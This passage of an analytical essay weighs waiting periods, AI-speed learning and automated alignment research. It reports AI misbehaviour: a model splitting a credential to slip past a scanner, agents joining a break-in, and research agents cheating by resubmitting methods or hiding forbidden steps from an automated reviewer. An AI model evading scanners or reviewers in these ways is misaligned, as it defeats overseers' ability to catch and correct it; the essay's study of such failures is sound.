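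The wait would help most with failures that people can discover and fix within those 60 to 90 days. In the simple model from earlier, learning prevents no accidents if versions arrive every two months, a fix takes three months and no lessons carry over. If the wait added its full length to the interval between versions, learning could prevent up to 25% of accidents with a 60-day wait and up to 40% with a 90-day wait. The real gain would probably be smaller, because companies could continue their research with older models during the wait. The wait also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models.

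Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will try a 14-day waiting period and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the waiting period, if a company kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay it by about two months. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. These estimates are uncertain and come from one forecasting model, but they suggest that slowing research matters more than postponing a single training run.

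David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big companies can easily absorb the plan's fixed costs, but start-ups and businesses that run many small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

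That answer makes Sacks's objection stronger, because rules for small models would impose those costs on more companies. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would be better. His objection also applies more to audits than to waiting periods. An audit may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, but a waiting period mostly restricts whoever has the best model and gives competitors time to catch up.

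In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race makes harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. This is a good reason for a government to set the rules, which Amodei also wants.

### Where AI differs from other technologies

Unlike a crack in a boiler, an AI model can change its behaviour to avoid inspection. When a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using a credential, the model split the credential into two pieces so that the scanner would not recognise it. If a new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one, but monitors are only a quarter as likely to catch each failure, the number of reported failures halves, and a company could easily mistake that for progress.

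People conceal failures in other fields too. Steamboat owners refused to help investigators, and the published article on the Vioxx trial left out three heart attacks. AI models leave unusually good evidence because they write out much of their reasoning. OpenAI's model wrote openly about what it was doing with the credential. Investigators will lose this advantage if models learn to omit such plans from their reasoning.

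All copies of a model also share its faults. Suppose a company runs 1,000 different programs, each with a separate 1% chance of failing in a crisis. About ten will fail, and the company can probably cope. If it runs 1,000 copies of one program, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but resilience helps much less when every copy fails at once. AI copies are not quite this uniform, because they receive different instructions and their behaviour is partly random. Many of the agents that used the message board before the Hugging Face break-in did not join the attack.

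Identical copies also make repair easier. American factories waited more than a century for safer boilers, whereas OpenAI restored the old version of ChatGPT for everyone in about a day. This helps trial and error, but only if the developer controls every copy and the fix works. A bad fix would spread just as quickly, as a faulty CrowdStrike file did.

The greatest difference may be that AI can help build its successor. A model might write training code or choose training examples that pass its own faults on, whereas a faulty aircraft doesn't design the next one. Using AI this way could also leave people less time to notice faults. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still chose research priorities and decided which results to pursue. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. People therefore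 still had chances to catch a fault, though they will have fewer as agents need less help.

Supporters of speed reply that better AI will also be needed for protection. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because they could secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He adds that this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness.

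### Can AI shorten its own learning time?

If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, fast progress need not leave less time to learn. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten failures that researchers could already measure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model. They tried each method with about 30 minutes of training, compared scores and built on the best ideas, for up to 48 hours in total.

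The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

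The comparison gave the agents two advantages. They could revise their methods after seeing the results, while the researchers could not, and their best score was the highest of about 150, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Even if all the methods were equally good and the scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The success on the unseen test is better evidence, because the agents could not keep trying until they got a lucky score on it.

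Agents cheated in about 38 (2.4%) of the 1,601 runs that Chen and colleagues monitored. Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others hid a forbidden step, such as using test data, from the automated reviewer. Like the agents, the reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of their weaknesses and missed other cases.

People had also noticed each failure, defined it and built several tests for it before the agents started. Having several tests mattered, because agents given only one found methods that did not generalise. The experiment therefore shows that AI can speed up the search for a remedy, but not that it can discover a hidden fault.

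When no good test exists, researchers have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI has done poorly at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

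Other tests give similar results. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models averaged about 51% on choices between research directions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers later published. The models often picked the same topics and methods as people, but rarely the same concrete plans. An unusual plan might simply be original, so experts also rated proposals without knowing who wrote them. They thought the AI proposals were less likely to succeed, especially those that resembled no human paper.

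Weak judgement matters less when experiments are easy to run. An agent that can try 150 methods doesn't need to predict which will work, as long as a reliable test identifies the best one. Weak judgement matters more for failures that a model hides or that nobody has thought to measure.

How much automated safety research helps depends on what else AI speeds up. Suppose a fix takes three months: one to explain the failure, one to find a remedy and one to install it. If a new generation of models arrives every six months and no lessons carry over from the last, learning can prevent at most 50% of the accidents a fault would cause. If AI finds the remedy ten times faster, the limit rises to 65%. But if AI also halves the time between generations, the limit falls to 30%. Automated safety research will help most if it also speeds up explaining failures and installing remedies, or if companies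 don't use all the time it saves to build the next model sooner.

### What would change their minds

OpenAI says that evidence from more capable models could change its approach. Since its argument depends on gradual progress, the strongest evidence against it should be a sudden jump in ability or a grave failure with no smaller ones beforehand. The company's position has already changed somewhat. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

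Narayanan and Kapoor offer their predictions as a test of whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. If AI transformed most industries within a few years, their case for relying on resilience would be much weaker. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But software companies can adopt AI unusually easily, so equally fast change in hospitals or power grids would be better evidence. Writers who follow Wildavsky should accept a safety rule if people can predict the danger and know how to prevent it, because he accepted prevention under those conditions.

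A longer record of harmless AI would probably not persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, because their argument is about systems far more capable than today's. Their view is therefore hard to test, as is Perrow's claim that some accidents are inevitable. But they should become more optimistic if researchers could repeatedly predict how much more capable models would behave before training them. Lifland would allow development to continue once people know "with high confidence" how to build such systems safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 letter calling for a ban on building superintelligence. Under the letter's proposal, the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

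In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His argument about 2023 also implies that a delay is pointless if people learn nothing from it. Companies could check whether they are learning by recording when they discover each fault during a waiting period. A 90-day wait adds little if they find nearly all the faults in the first 14 days, and is too short if they are still finding serious ones on day 90.
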